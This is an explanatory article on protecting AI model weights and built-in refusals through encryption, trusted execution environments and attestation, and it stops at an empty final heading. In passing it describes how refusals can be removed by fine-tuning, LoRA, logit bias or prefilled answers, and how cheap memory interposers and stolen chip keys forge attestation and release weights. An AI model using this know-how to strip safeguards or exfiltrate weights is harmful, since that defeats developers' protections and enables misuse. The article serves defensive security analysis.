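# Security built into AI models and the hardware that runs them: protected weights, trusted execution and built-in refusal

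## What is protected, from whom, and where a protection can sit

Built-in security for AI models is protection inside a language model or the chip that runs it, rather than in the software and staff around them. A language model is a program with a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the program produces useful text. Some designs encrypt the weights so that only approved hardware can read them. Others change the weights so that the model declines harmful requests, or keeps declining them after someone has tried to train that behavior away. Still others remove dangerous knowledge from the model or keep it out from the start.

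Interest in these designs grew with open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, run and change. The developer of such a model cannot see what people do with it and cannot recall it. In July 2025, three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, argued in *Beyond the Binary* that it is therefore essential to embed safeguards "directly into model architecture" (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). They named three candidates: TAR, which is meant to make safeguards survive later training; Deep-Lock, which encrypts the weights under a key; and unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. They used "architecture" loosely, since all three methods change a network's weights but not its architecture, which is the set of parts it has and how they connect.

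Özcan and colleagues rated all three as early-stage. Sixteen months later, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) still knew of no demonstration of encrypted weights or GPU-held keys at the scale of the largest models. They were writing in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

Open-weight models now trail closed ones by only a few months. According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. On its own index, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The lag is a little longer for hacking skills. *Open-weight AI models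 are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch's Barry, puts it at six to seven months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If these lags hold, a dangerous skill that first appears behind a company's filters will be available in a downloadable model about half a year later.

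These figures overstate what an ordinary downloader can run, though. The weights of Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same line, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended set-up uses 64 or more AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a Mozilla study in which the best open model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of the index, a gap of more than four months.

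### How a model produces a word

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, 8,192 of them in a typical model with 70 billion weights. The list passes through a stack of layers, perhaps 80. Each layer multiplies the list by large tables of weights (matrices), mixes in information from earlier tokens, and adds the result back to the list. The intermediate lists, called activations, exist only while the model runs and differ with every prompt, whereas the weights stay the same.

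After the last layer comes the output layer, one more matrix, which converts the final list into a score $z_i$ for every token in the vocabulary. The program turns scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

It picks a token accordingly, appends it to the text and starts again for the next one.

A refusal is produced in this way. Suppose that after a harmful request the token "Sorry" scores 4 and "Sure" scores 2. "Sorry" is then $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as "Sure". If someone changes the weights so that "Sure" gains 3 points, "Sure" becomes about 2.7 times as likely as "Sorry". In an ordinary model, the tendency to refuse is spread through the same numbers that determine the rest of its behavior, so a defender has no separate refusal switch to lock. Anyone who can modify the weights, the activations or the final scores can shift that tendency.

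### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. For each example, the program calculates how probable the model made the wanted answer, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would make that answer more probable. Developers use this to teach a model refusal by training it on harmful requests paired with polite refusals. An attacker can run the same procedure with the refusals replaced by answers.

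Doing this to all the weights is expensive. With the usual method the computer holds about 16 bytes for each weight during training, which for 70 billion weights comes to more than a terabyte of fast memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids most of that. It freezes each original matrix $W$ and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix and a rank of 16, $B$ measures 8,192 by 16 and $A$ measures 16 by 8,192. Together they hold 2 × 16 × 8,192 = 262,144 numbers, 1/256 of the 67,108,864 in $W$. $A$ reduces the incoming list of 8,192 numbers to 16, the rank, and $B$ expands those 16 back to 8,192. The correction can therefore change the activations in at most 16 independent directions, which is enough for many purposes. It fits in half a megabyte per matrix, and people can share it separately from the model. They can also add it permanently to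 $W$, after which the model runs at its original speed.

### Two aims under one word

"Security" here covers two aims: keeping the weights secret and unaltered, and stopping the model from helping with harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) separates security mitigations, which reduce the chance that someone takes the weights out of the laboratory, from deployment mitigations, which reduce the chance that someone misuses the running model.

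A developer can keep a model's weights secret and still fail completely to prevent misuse, or the reverse. Even if the weights are perfectly secured, the model will tell a paying customer how to make a poison if nobody trained it to refuse. A model anyone can download may still be of little use to a poisoner if it never learned the chemistry. Preventing misuse does depend on protecting the weights, but mostly not the other way round. As Shah and colleagues point out, whoever gets the weights can often remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, so a theft threatens both aims. A jailbreak, which is a prompt worded to get round the model's refusals, produces a harmful answer but doesn't expose the weights.

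The model also needs protection from alteration. An intruder on the developer's server can weaken the refusals or plant a hidden trigger without copying anything, and the change affects everyone who uses the service afterwards.

### Five attackers, sorted by what they can touch

A user who can only send prompts and read the replies can try many wordings, but the developer can watch every exchange and close the account.

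The customer of a fine-tuning service uploads examples, and the developer uses them to train a copy of the model on its own machines. The customer changes the copy's weights without ever seeing them. This case is easy to overlook because the model never leaves the developer's machines, but Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning services can override the guardrails of hosted models.

The operator has administrator rights or physical access to the computer that runs the model. They can normally read the memory, copy the disk and replace the program.

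A thief with a copy of the weights can work on the model without supervision or a deadline. A lawful holder can do the same things technically and differs only in being bound by a licence, which restrains only people who fear a lawsuit. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

Attackers of every kind on this list vary in money and skill. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users with off-the-shelf bypass tools, skilled developers with one machine and LoRA, professional teams that can retrain a whole model, and actors with resources like a developer's own. These tiers matter less for a downloadable model, because one competent team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien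 and colleagues (2026) count thousands of open-weight text models that people have already fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. A developer who releases a model for download therefore has to plan for the most capable person who might try to remove its safeguards, since that person has to succeed only once.

### The test: who can edit it, who can skip it

A safeguard constrains only those who cannot edit or skip it. Editing it means changing the numbers or code that make it up, and skipping it means running the model without it.

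A content filter is a separate program that checks prompts and answers. Users who can only send prompts to the developer's server cannot switch the filter off, but anyone who downloads it along with the model can choose not to run it. Casper and colleagues call such external tools trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) also distinguishes these add-ons from defences inside the model, which a holder cannot easily separate from it. The institute still considers add-ons useful in open releases because they prevent accidents, hinder unsophisticated misusers, and give honest firms safeguards to build into their products.

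Moving a safeguard into the weights makes it hard to skip, but editing the weights can still remove it. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, so a defender can only hope to make the work onerous. The test therefore measures a degree of tamper resistance, meaning the effort, data and computing it takes to remove a safeguard while keeping the model useful.

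Knowledge the model never learned is a special case because an attacker has nothing to remove and must instead supply the missing material, by training the model on it or pasting it into the prompt.

The table applies the test to the main kinds of protection.

| Protection | Attacker it addresses | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and monitoring around the model | Prompt-only user; in part the fine-tuning customer | The developer runs the only copy |
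| Refusal training: the model learns to decline harmful requests | Prompt-only user | The weights stay as the developer left them, and no wording gets round them |
| Refusal head (an added output layer that makes refusing words more probable) or internal detector (a small classifier that reads the activations) | Prompt-only user | Whoever runs the model leaves the added part connected |
| Encryption of the stored weights | Thief who copies the file | The key is somewhere else, and the cipher holds |
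| Trusted execution environment: an area of the chip closed to the machine's operator, with attestation, a signed statement of the software and settings in use | Operator of the machine; thief who comes in through that machine | The chip's isolation and the signing keys hold, and the approved software does not leak |
| Key-locked model: weights that work properly only with a secret key or on particular hardware | Thief; lawful holder without the key | Nobody can copy the key or repair the weights by training |
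| Tamper-resistant training | Fine-tuning customer, thief, lawful holder | The attacker spends less, or tries less variety, than the defence can withstand |
| Unlearning | Everyone who lacks the knowledge, including holders of the weights | The knowledge is gone and not merely hidden |
| Data filtering: the developer removes hazardous documents before training | The same people | The filter caught the documents, and the attacker cannot supply the content |
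| Removable module: a part trained to hold one capability, which the developer leaves out | Holders of the reduced model | The capability is in that part only, and the part stays out of reach |

Some of the assumptions in the last column are much safer than others. The safest is probably that the ciphers will hold. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) recounts that when Anthropic published new findings on lattice cryptography in late November 2026, amid alarmed headlines, a review group of cryptographers found no practical break of any deployed standard. The least safe is that the owner of a computer will keep running a filter they don't want.

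### One developer, four offers

The example from here on is an invented developer with a model of 70 billion weights, which fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. The developer wants to offer the model in four ways.

When a developer offers a model through its own service, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls. The possible attackers are users who send prompts, fine-tuning customers if the developer sells fine-tuning, and thieves who break in. If the developer rents the servers, the cloud company is also an operator. The developer can use every protection in the table, including the filters.

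When a model runs in a customer's data centre, such as a hospital's, it may share a machine with patient records that are not allowed to leave the premises. The hospital's administrators operate the machine, so the developer worries that they will copy the weights, while the hospital worries about what the developer's software does with the records.

The developer ships a smaller version of the model to run on users' devices, which makes every owner of a phone or laptop an operator with physical access to the hardware. A device may be offline for weeks, so the developer cannot monitor it reliably. One owner who extracts the weights can share them with all the others.

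When a developer offers the full model as a free download, the people who hold it do so lawfully, and the developer will never meet them. The developer can't withhold a key, because the release is meant to let everyone run and change the model. Only what the developer did to the weights before release can still protect it. The model's size also offers little protection, because at half a byte per weight, a common level of compression, it takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on a single high-end graphics card.

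A developer can move from the first offer to the last but cannot go back, which is an argument for taking them in order. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) commits Thinking Machines Lab, the American company behind the open-weight Inkling models, to choosing, step by step, the most open option that the evidence supports. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI did much the same with GLM-5.3 in 2026, first letting vetted security partners try the model in controlled settings, then widening access through its own interface, and releasing the weights last, after the safety evaluations.

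## Running a model inside trusted hardware

Encryption protects weights on a disk or a network, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Cryptographers can compute on data that stays encrypted, but this is very slow. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts the overhead at up to 10,000 times, with small image-recognition networks taking minutes to run. In practice, then, a language model's weights must be readable somewhere in the machine. A trusted execution environment (TEE) allows only approved software to read them there, so even the people who run the machine cannot. Engineers call this confidential inference.

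Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) distinguishes between the model's owner, the data's owner and the machine's provider. Each owner wants to keep secrets from everyone else. In the invented developer's second offer, the hospital owns the data and provides the machine, and the developer owns only the model.

### From the disk to the answer

When a doctor at the hospital asks the model whether two drugs interact, most of the protection must already be in place.

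Before delivery, the developer encrypts the 140-gigabyte file of weights and keeps the key on its own server. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes shipping the encrypted model inside a container image, the standard package for cloud software. Without encryption, anyone who could read the hospital's disk or its backups could copy the model, including an administrator, a burglar or the firm that stores the backups. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an insecure backup of the weights can defeat this protection, so the developer needs to secure its own copies too.

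The hospital's server then starts a virtual machine, a complete computer imitated in software. A program called the hypervisor manages virtual machines, and on ordinary hardware it can read and write all their memory, so whoever controls it could copy or overwrite the weights. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how one common family of server processors prevents this. A small security processor on the same chip generates an encryption key for each virtual machine and loads it straight into the memory controller, so the hypervisor never has it. The hypervisor still decides which physical piece of memory each address refers to, so it could substitute an old or different piece for the right one. The hardware therefore also checks every relevant access and raises an error if something has changed.

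As the virtual machine starts, the chip also computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. Engineers call this hash a measurement. It guards against an operator who starts a doctored version of the software that would accept the key and then write the weights to an unprotected disk.

The developer's key server is elsewhere and must verify that the measurement is genuine. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works with TDX, Intel's counterpart to SEV-SNP. The virtual machine obtains a report of its measurements from the processor and passes it to a separate protected program on the same server, which signs the report with a key that Intel has certified. An operator without such a key cannot forge a report for doctored software.

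The GPU, the chip that does most of the multiplying, needs its own attestation, or the operator could connect one whose memory is open to inspection. NVIDIA burns a private key into each GPU at manufacture. When the GPU boots, it creates a second key and signs it with the first. The checking program sends a random number that it uses only once. The GPU returns that number with its firmware measurements, all signed with the second key, which shows that the report is not a recording from an uncompromised machine. The checking program then follows the certificates back to NVIDIA, confirms that none has been withdrawn, and compares each measurement with NVIDIA's reference value. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains that a program on the main processor also handles the readable prompts and weights, so that processor must be protected from inspection too.

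The developer's server releases the key only at this point. Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that the company OPAQUE published in September 2026, describes the exchange in detail. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), the hardware ties together the one-time challenge, the measurement of the running software and a transport key specific to this startup in signed evidence. The server checks the signatures, the certificates and the freshness of the evidence, then encrypts the model's key so that only this virtual machine can decrypt it. If the signed evidence did not include the transport key, an operator in the middle could substitute their own key and read the server's reply.

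OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud. The public demonstration is much weaker because it runs both sides in one ordinary program with invented evidence, and its 91 tests skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Passing those tests shows that the protocol's logic works, but does not verify anything about a buyer's own machine.

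The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory, but an administrator with legitimate access could still read them there, even if the hardware works perfectly. Many data centres manage their software with a system called Kubernetes, and Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command session inside a confidential virtual machine. Their system, EnclaveX, also measures the application, gives the key only to that application, and disables the functions that would copy the virtual machine's memory to a file. A developer should therefore ask whether the approved software lets anyone log in.

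The weights travel from the main processor to the GPU over a connector, where someone could attach a device to record or change them. To prevent this, the two chips agree on a session key and encrypt the traffic. Large models also need links between several GPUs. Chrapek and colleagues note that the H100 doesn't protect its direct links to other GPUs, so confidential traffic has to take a slower route through the main processor. The H100 also doesn't encrypt its main memory, although it blocks the host's software from reading it. NVIDIA's later Blackwell generation encrypts both the links and the memory. The choice of GPU matters for the developer's 140-gigabyte model, which won't fit on one 94-gigabyte H100 but will fit on one Blackwell B200, which has 183 gigabytes available.

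The doctor's question arrives encrypted. The virtual machine decrypts it, runs the model, and encrypts the answer before sending it back. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation typically happens once, at the start, and doesn't delay individual requests.

The hospital also needs a way to check for itself that the sealed program doesn't send patient records out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the data owner be able to confirm which program is running and audit where the data goes. An administrator who is allowed to inspect the program's code, but not the weights, can do this without putting the secrecy of the weights at risk.

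Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design for AI chips that lack these features. A small program, the trusted loader, runs in its own virtual machine, decrypts the weights and sends them to the chip. It accepts only programs that Anthropic's build server has signed after several engineers reviewed them. The rest of the serving software can change often because it never handles readable data. Anthropic still depends on its cloud companies for the hypervisor and the physical security of the data centre, so this design protects less against the operator than the hospital's does.

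### Showing which model is running

Keeping a weights file secret doesn't guarantee that it is the right file. To let others check where the file came from, the developer signs its hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then detect a change to even one weight. Red Hat's scheme both encrypts and signs the weights.

On an ordinary machine, the operator can skip this check, as they can skip a filter. In a TEE, the check can be part of the measured software. Removing it changes the measurement, so the key server withholds the key. This also helps protect the developer's own service, where an intruder might otherwise replace the model with a copy whose refusals no longer work.

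A regulator or a customer wants to know whether the model that passed the safety tests is the one now answering. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) write in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that suspicions that an organisation runs a different program from the one it claims are "not uncommon". In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) propose a way to check that the tested model is the one running, without publishing its weights. They call it property attestation, because it covers facts about a model as well as the software that runs it.

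When a model takes a test inside a TEE, PAL\*M computes four hashes and puts them in the report that the hardware signs:

$$h(M),\quad h(T),\quad h(D),\quad h(s)$$

$M$ is the model, $T$ the program that splits text into tokens, $D$ the test set and $s$ the score. When the model later answers a question $q$ with a reply $r$, the signed report contains

$$h(q),\quad h(M),\quad h(T),\quad h(r)$$

The outsider compares the two values of $h(M)$. If the hospital's administrators had replaced the tested model with a fine-tuned copy, the values would differ.

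Developers often compress a model before they serve it, and compression changes the hash too. PAL\*M can record that one model was made from another by a named method, such as compression or fine-tuning, so an outsider can trace the served model back to the tested one. A simpler option is to test the compressed version, which may behave differently from the original.

Attesting to training or fine-tuning is harder, because the data may be too large for protected memory. The training program reads it from an ordinary disk in random order, and an attacker could change a record between two readings. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as it comes in, together with its position number, and multiplies the results:

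$$H(D)=\prod_i h(d_i \,\|\, i)$$

Here $d_i$ is the record at position $i$, the bars mean that the two are joined, and the multiplication takes place in a large finite number system. The product doesn't depend on the order in which the records are read, but it changes if a record is altered or misplaced.

Chantasantitam and colleagues built a prototype with Intel TDX and one H100, using language models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters for fine-tuning, evaluation and inference. They report that common operations took less than 11 percent longer than in the same TEE without PAL\*M. The disk method added much more time to simple work. Computing word statistics over a large collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332, but the extra time was negligible when the whole collection was in protected memory. They also checked the protocol with a formal proof tool, under assumptions that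 exclude physical attacks and leaks through timing. A signed score does not show that the safety test itself was a good one.

### An operator who cannot retrain the model

Most importantly, the hospital's administrators cannot fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. Fine-tuning requires reading the weights and writing new ones, but the weights are readable only inside the virtual machine, and the approved software has no training function. If the administrators add one, the measurement changes and the machine gets no key the next time it starts.

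Trusted hardware can therefore protect a safeguard that is part of the model, such as built-in refusal. The administrators have only an encrypted file, so they cannot train the refusal away. They can still try to get around it with cleverly worded prompts, as users of the developer's own service can. The hardware does not make the refusal any better at resisting those prompts.

This protection holds only if the approved software offers no other way to change the model's behavior. Many serving programs can load a LoRA correction while they run. If the developer built its model from a public one, an administrator could train a correction on the public version and try it on the protected one. Some programs let the caller add points to the scores of chosen tokens, and adding three points to "Sure" would have the effect described in the first section without changing any weights. Others let the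 caller write the opening words of the answer. A developer who wants the refusal to hold has to remove or limit these functions before approving the software, because the hardware will protect the approved program even if it lets the operator turn refusal off.

A developer that lets customers fine-tune its model on their own examples can run the training inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and keep the weights secret throughout. The examples may still remove the model's refusals, because the TEE doesn't block training that the developer has authorised.

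The same mechanism can make an external filter compulsory. If a virtual machine's measurement includes the filter, an operator can't leave it out. Anthropic suggests that its trusted loader might one day require a signature from a safety classifier before it runs the model. A request the classifier had not approved would then produce no answer, whatever the rest of the serving software did.

In the developer's own service, the threat is more likely to come from an employee or an intruder with an employee's access. Shah and colleagues want only a few people to have access to the weights on their own authority, with everyone else using restricted interfaces. A TEE can enforce this rule in hardware. For models with dangerous abilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic go further, suggesting that the weights be inaccessible from the start of training, even to the company that owns them. They refer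 to the two highest of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. These two levels are meant to withstand state-sponsored thieves, and for them RAND calls for a TEE with physical protections, a key generated and stored inside it, and audited software.

None of this can help with the free download, which hands out the weights in readable form.

### What it costs

Chrapek and colleagues rented an H100 GPU with 94 gigabytes of memory from Azure and used the serving program vLLM to run the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Turning on the confidential mode reduced the number of tokens produced per second by 4 to 8 percent. The loss shrank as the GPU handled more requests at once and as prompts got longer.

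Suppose a server produces 1,000 tokens a second without protection and 920 to 960 with it. The server costs the same per hour either way, so each token costs about 4 to 9 percent more with protection. At $10 an hour, a million tokens would cost $2.78 without protection and between $2.89 and $3.02 with it.

Schambach and colleagues measured a far larger loss on the H200, a close relative of the H100. They ran Llama 3.1 8B with NVIDIA's serving software and 8-bit weights. Throughput fell by 63 percent with one request at a time and by 35 percent with 64 at a time. The overhead their paper describes as negligible is that of adding EnclaveX to a virtual machine that is already confidential.

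A likely reason for the disagreement comes from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They compared runs on one server with eight B200 GPUs, changing only whether the confidential features of the processor and the GPUs were on. The main processor sends the GPU a stream of small jobs, and the encrypted command channel adds about 12 microseconds to each. With $n$ jobs in each step of producing a token,

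$$\text{added time per step} \approx n \times 12\ \text{microseconds}$$

A 9-billion-parameter model running under vLLM needed about 185 jobs per step, so the expected delay was 2.2 milliseconds per step. The measured step time rose from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, and throughput fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second. Because the added time per job doesn't depend on how much work the job contains, it slows small, fast models with few users the most.

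Engineers can avoid most of this loss by bundling the jobs so that the processor sends them as one. In a simulated model, bundling everything cut the time per step from 2.41 times normal to 1.04 times. Another large loss occurs when the GPU waits for each finished token to travel back to the main processor. A standard version of the serving program SGLang lost 34 to 39 percent this way, and NVIDIA's patches removed nearly all of that loss.

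With these corrections, Asad and Grunseid measured losses of about 1.5 percent for a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs and about 3 percent on eight. The test closest to the hospital's case used a compressed 72-billion-parameter model on a single B200. The loss stayed within measurement noise as simultaneous requests rose to 32. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2 percent and the maximum was 6.5 percent.

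When several GPUs share the work, performance drops more for short answers than for long ones. On eight GPUs, the loss was 14 percent for answers of 256 tokens but only about 1 percent for answers of 2,048 tokens. A hospital that uses the model to put one-word labels on patient notes should expect a larger loss than one that uses it to write reports. Training performance on eight GPUs fell by 10 to 13 percent.

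Encryption also delays each start, because it slows the transfer of the weights across the connector. Asad and Grunseid measured transfer speeds of 3.5 to 10 gigabytes a second, depending on the test, compared with about 52 without encryption. At those speeds, the developer's 140 gigabytes of weights take 14 to 40 seconds to load instead of about 3.

Many of these figures come from people with an interest in them. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a company in this field. NVIDIA advertises up to 98 percent of normal performance for its own chips. Chrapek and colleagues, at the university ETH Zurich, received hardware and support from Intel. The wide gap between well-tuned and standard software is a better guide for buyers, who should ask for a test with the model and serving program they plan to use and their typical answer length.

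### What the hardware leaves open

A TEE doesn't stop harmful prompts from reaching the model. A jailbreak that works on the developer's own service also works on the same model in the hospital, where it may be harder to notice. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists as a benefit of such systems that the provider can't read users' queries, even under a subpoena. But a developer who can't read the queries also can't spot someone trying a hundred wordings of a harmful request and close the account. Any monitoring has to run inside the protected area, and the developer and its customers have to agree on what it may report.

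The hardware also does not stop someone from copying a model through its answers. A customer can collect many replies and train another model to imitate them. The copy will be imperfect, but its owner can read and change all its weights, and can leave the refusals out of the training examples. Anthropic also proposes limiting the data that leaves servers holding readable weights. Such a limit can block bulk theft of the weights while still letting through all the answers an imitator needs. At about four bytes per token, a server that sends 1,000 tokens a second would take more than a year to send 140 gigabytes.

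An owner can also run harmful code in a TEE. The hardware identifies a program but doesn't check whether it is harmful, and whoever controls the key decides which programs to approve. Asad and colleagues note that attestation correctly reports the measurement of software with a hidden back door but doesn't reveal the back door. A criminal with a downloaded model that no longer refuses harmful requests can rent a confidential machine, and the cloud company then can't see what the model is doing. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* acknowledges that the cloud company has no assurance that a customer's program is harmless.

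Some ordinary weaknesses also remain. A bug in the approved software can leak the weights through a permitted channel. Cohere, a Canadian model developer, warns in the *Security Model* for its confidential service that outsiders can still see the timing and size of messages and that the operator can stop the machine at any time. The protection also depends on nobody physically attacking the running chips, which researchers have already done successfully. OPAQUE concedes that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the chip itself or from someone who has extracted its key.

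### Who uses it in 2026

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered confidential virtual machines by 2025. Chrapek and colleagues found H100s with confidential mode in regular service at Google and Microsoft.

Early uses mostly protected the customer's data. Duality Technologies (2025), a privacy company, ran Mistral 7B on confidential H100s at Google Cloud so that its clients could query sensitive documents. Mistral 7B is an open-weight model, so there were no secret weights to protect. Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted protects both the customer's data and the model's weights. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, it combines a confidential virtual machine with confidential GPUs because both prompts and weights pass through GPU memory.

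In 2026 more suppliers began to sell weight protection as a separate product. In March, Corvex (2026), which rents out GPUs, announced early access to a service that hides a developer's weights from Corvex itself. Its announcement describes encrypted GPU memory on both Blackwell and the H100's generation, although Chrapek and colleagues say the H100's memory is not encrypted. OPAQUE's standard, released as a developer preview, also protects weights on machines the customer controls.

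Other products serve both purposes in the customer's own data centre, as the hypothetical hospital wants. VAST Data, a data-storage company, lets the customer keep the keys to the data and the developer keep the keys to the model. Fortanix (2026), a security company, offers to run proprietary models from leading laboratories even on machines cut off from the internet. Fortanix's list of supporters in October included the speech-model companies ElevenLabs and Deepgram but none of the largest language-model developers.

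Those developers have said less about their own use. In June 2025, Anthropic described its work as an early sketch aimed at protecting both weights and users, and did not promise a product. The LessWrong essay gives about a 70 percent chance that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. Model size alone is probably not the obstacle, since Asad and Grunseid ran a 397-billion-parameter model confidentially on eight GPUs, though that was a public model on a single server.

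## How trusted hardware fails, and what tamper-proof chips would add

The makers of trusted hardware promise to protect a model from whoever controls the machine's software, but not from someone who opens the case and attaches a device while the machine is running. The hospital's administrators could attack in either way, since they manage the server and hold the key to the server room.

### The attacker whom the makers leave out

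AMD's SEV-SNP, as Asad and colleagues describe it, treats the hypervisor and everyone who administers it as hostile. It still relies on AMD, the software inside the virtual machine, and whoever physically hosts the running hardware. In a public cloud, one company usually manages the hypervisor and guards the building, so customers who use SEV-SNP to protect themselves from that company's administrators still have to trust the company not to tamper with the hardware. This is fairly reasonable for a large cloud, because a hacker or dishonest employee can attack the hypervisor remotely, but attacking the chip takes tools and time beside one particular server. It is less reasonable in the hospital, where the possible attackers work near the server.

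According to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), memory encryption stops passive physical attacks, such as removing the memory and reading it elsewhere, but Intel and AMD both exclude active tampering with a running machine from the attacks they aim to protect against. They also exclude side channels, which are leaks through such things as timing or patterns of memory use. Programmers can deal with most side channels in their own applications, as *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out, whereas physical attacks force users to trust the place where the machine is kept.

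### Two cheap devices

A server's main memory sits on small boards that plug into slots near the processor, which encrypts data before sending it to them. An interposer is a circuit that fits between a board and its slot, so the traffic to that board passes through it. In autumn 2025, two research teams showed that tapping this traffic doesn't require a well-equipped laboratory, although people had assumed for years that it did.

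A team from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, an interposer for DDR4, an older type of memory. KU Leuven says it cost less than 50 euros to build. The researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), say the device behaves normally during startup and passes every trust check, then, when a switch is flipped, redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls. The team used it against AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's SGX, an older system that protects single programs.

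The other attack, TEE.fail, works on current DDR5 memory and reads the memory traffic without changing it. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for this at about $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts. They extracted the key that underlies attestation from fully updated Intel machines, which let them sign any attestation report they liked. On AMD's newest server chips, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. Those chips can prevent the hypervisor from seeing even the encrypted memory, but they can't hide what travels over the wires to memory.

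Both attacks exploit the way these processors encrypt memory:

$$c = E_k(a, m)$$

Here $m$ is the data, $a$ its address in memory, $k$ the key and $c$ the ciphertext, which is what an interposer can see. Including the address makes equal data at two addresses look different. But nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Suppose a program writes either 0 or 1 to one address, depending on a secret. Someone watching the wires sees two ciphertexts recur there, and once they know which is which, they can read the secret without breaking the cipher. Someone who can redirect addresses can also put an old ciphertext back at its original address, where it still decrypts correctly. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) calls this repetition a major root cause of both attacks.

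Intel's older SGX scheme for PCs gave stronger protection because it varied the encryption with every write, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up this stronger protection to support servers, which needed up to a terabyte. The developer's 140 gigabytes of weights, which pass through main memory on their way to the GPU, are about 270 times what the older scheme could protect.

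### What one stolen key would give the hospital

The hospital's administrators could use the attestation key from their own processor to sign a false report that the approved software is running. The signature would be valid for a genuine, fully updated chip, so the developer's key server would send the decryption key for the weights. The administrators could then decrypt the file on an ordinary machine, without copying 140 gigabytes through an interposer, and fine-tune the model to remove its refusals.

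The separate check on the GPU may not protect the developer either. Chuang and colleagues ran a chat interface for a language model without any hardware protection and passed the check by presenting an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer. This worked because the one-time number in a GPU's report doesn't tie the GPU to a particular machine.

Most of the systems the researchers broke were blockchain services, where strangers join with their own hardware and attestation is the only reason to trust them. One of these, BuilderNet, handles millions of dollars a month. When the attack became public, The Hacker News (2025) reported no known use of it outside research.

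An attacker can also get at the signing key through a flaw in the chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs on it. Each AMD server processor contains a secret seed, fixed at manufacture. The chip computes its signing key from the seed $s$ and the version $v$ of its firmware:

$$k_{\text{sign}} = f(s, v)$$

Asad and colleagues describe how researchers combined several firmware flaws on the first generation of SEV-SNP chips to extract this seed, which let them forge signed reports. Stealing the seed defeats all the checks in the previous section at once, because the software measurement, the one-time number and the transport key are all fields in the signed report, and the thief can fill them in as they wish.

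A firmware update closes the flaw but doesn't make a chip trustworthy again once its seed has been stolen. The chip uses the seed to compute a new signing key for the new firmware, and anyone else who has the seed can compute the same key. A key server has to stop accepting that chip, which requires someone to notice the theft first. Until then, a server that accepts any genuine AMD processor will also accept forgeries signed with that chip's key, no matter who sends them or from where.

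### What Intel and AMD did about it

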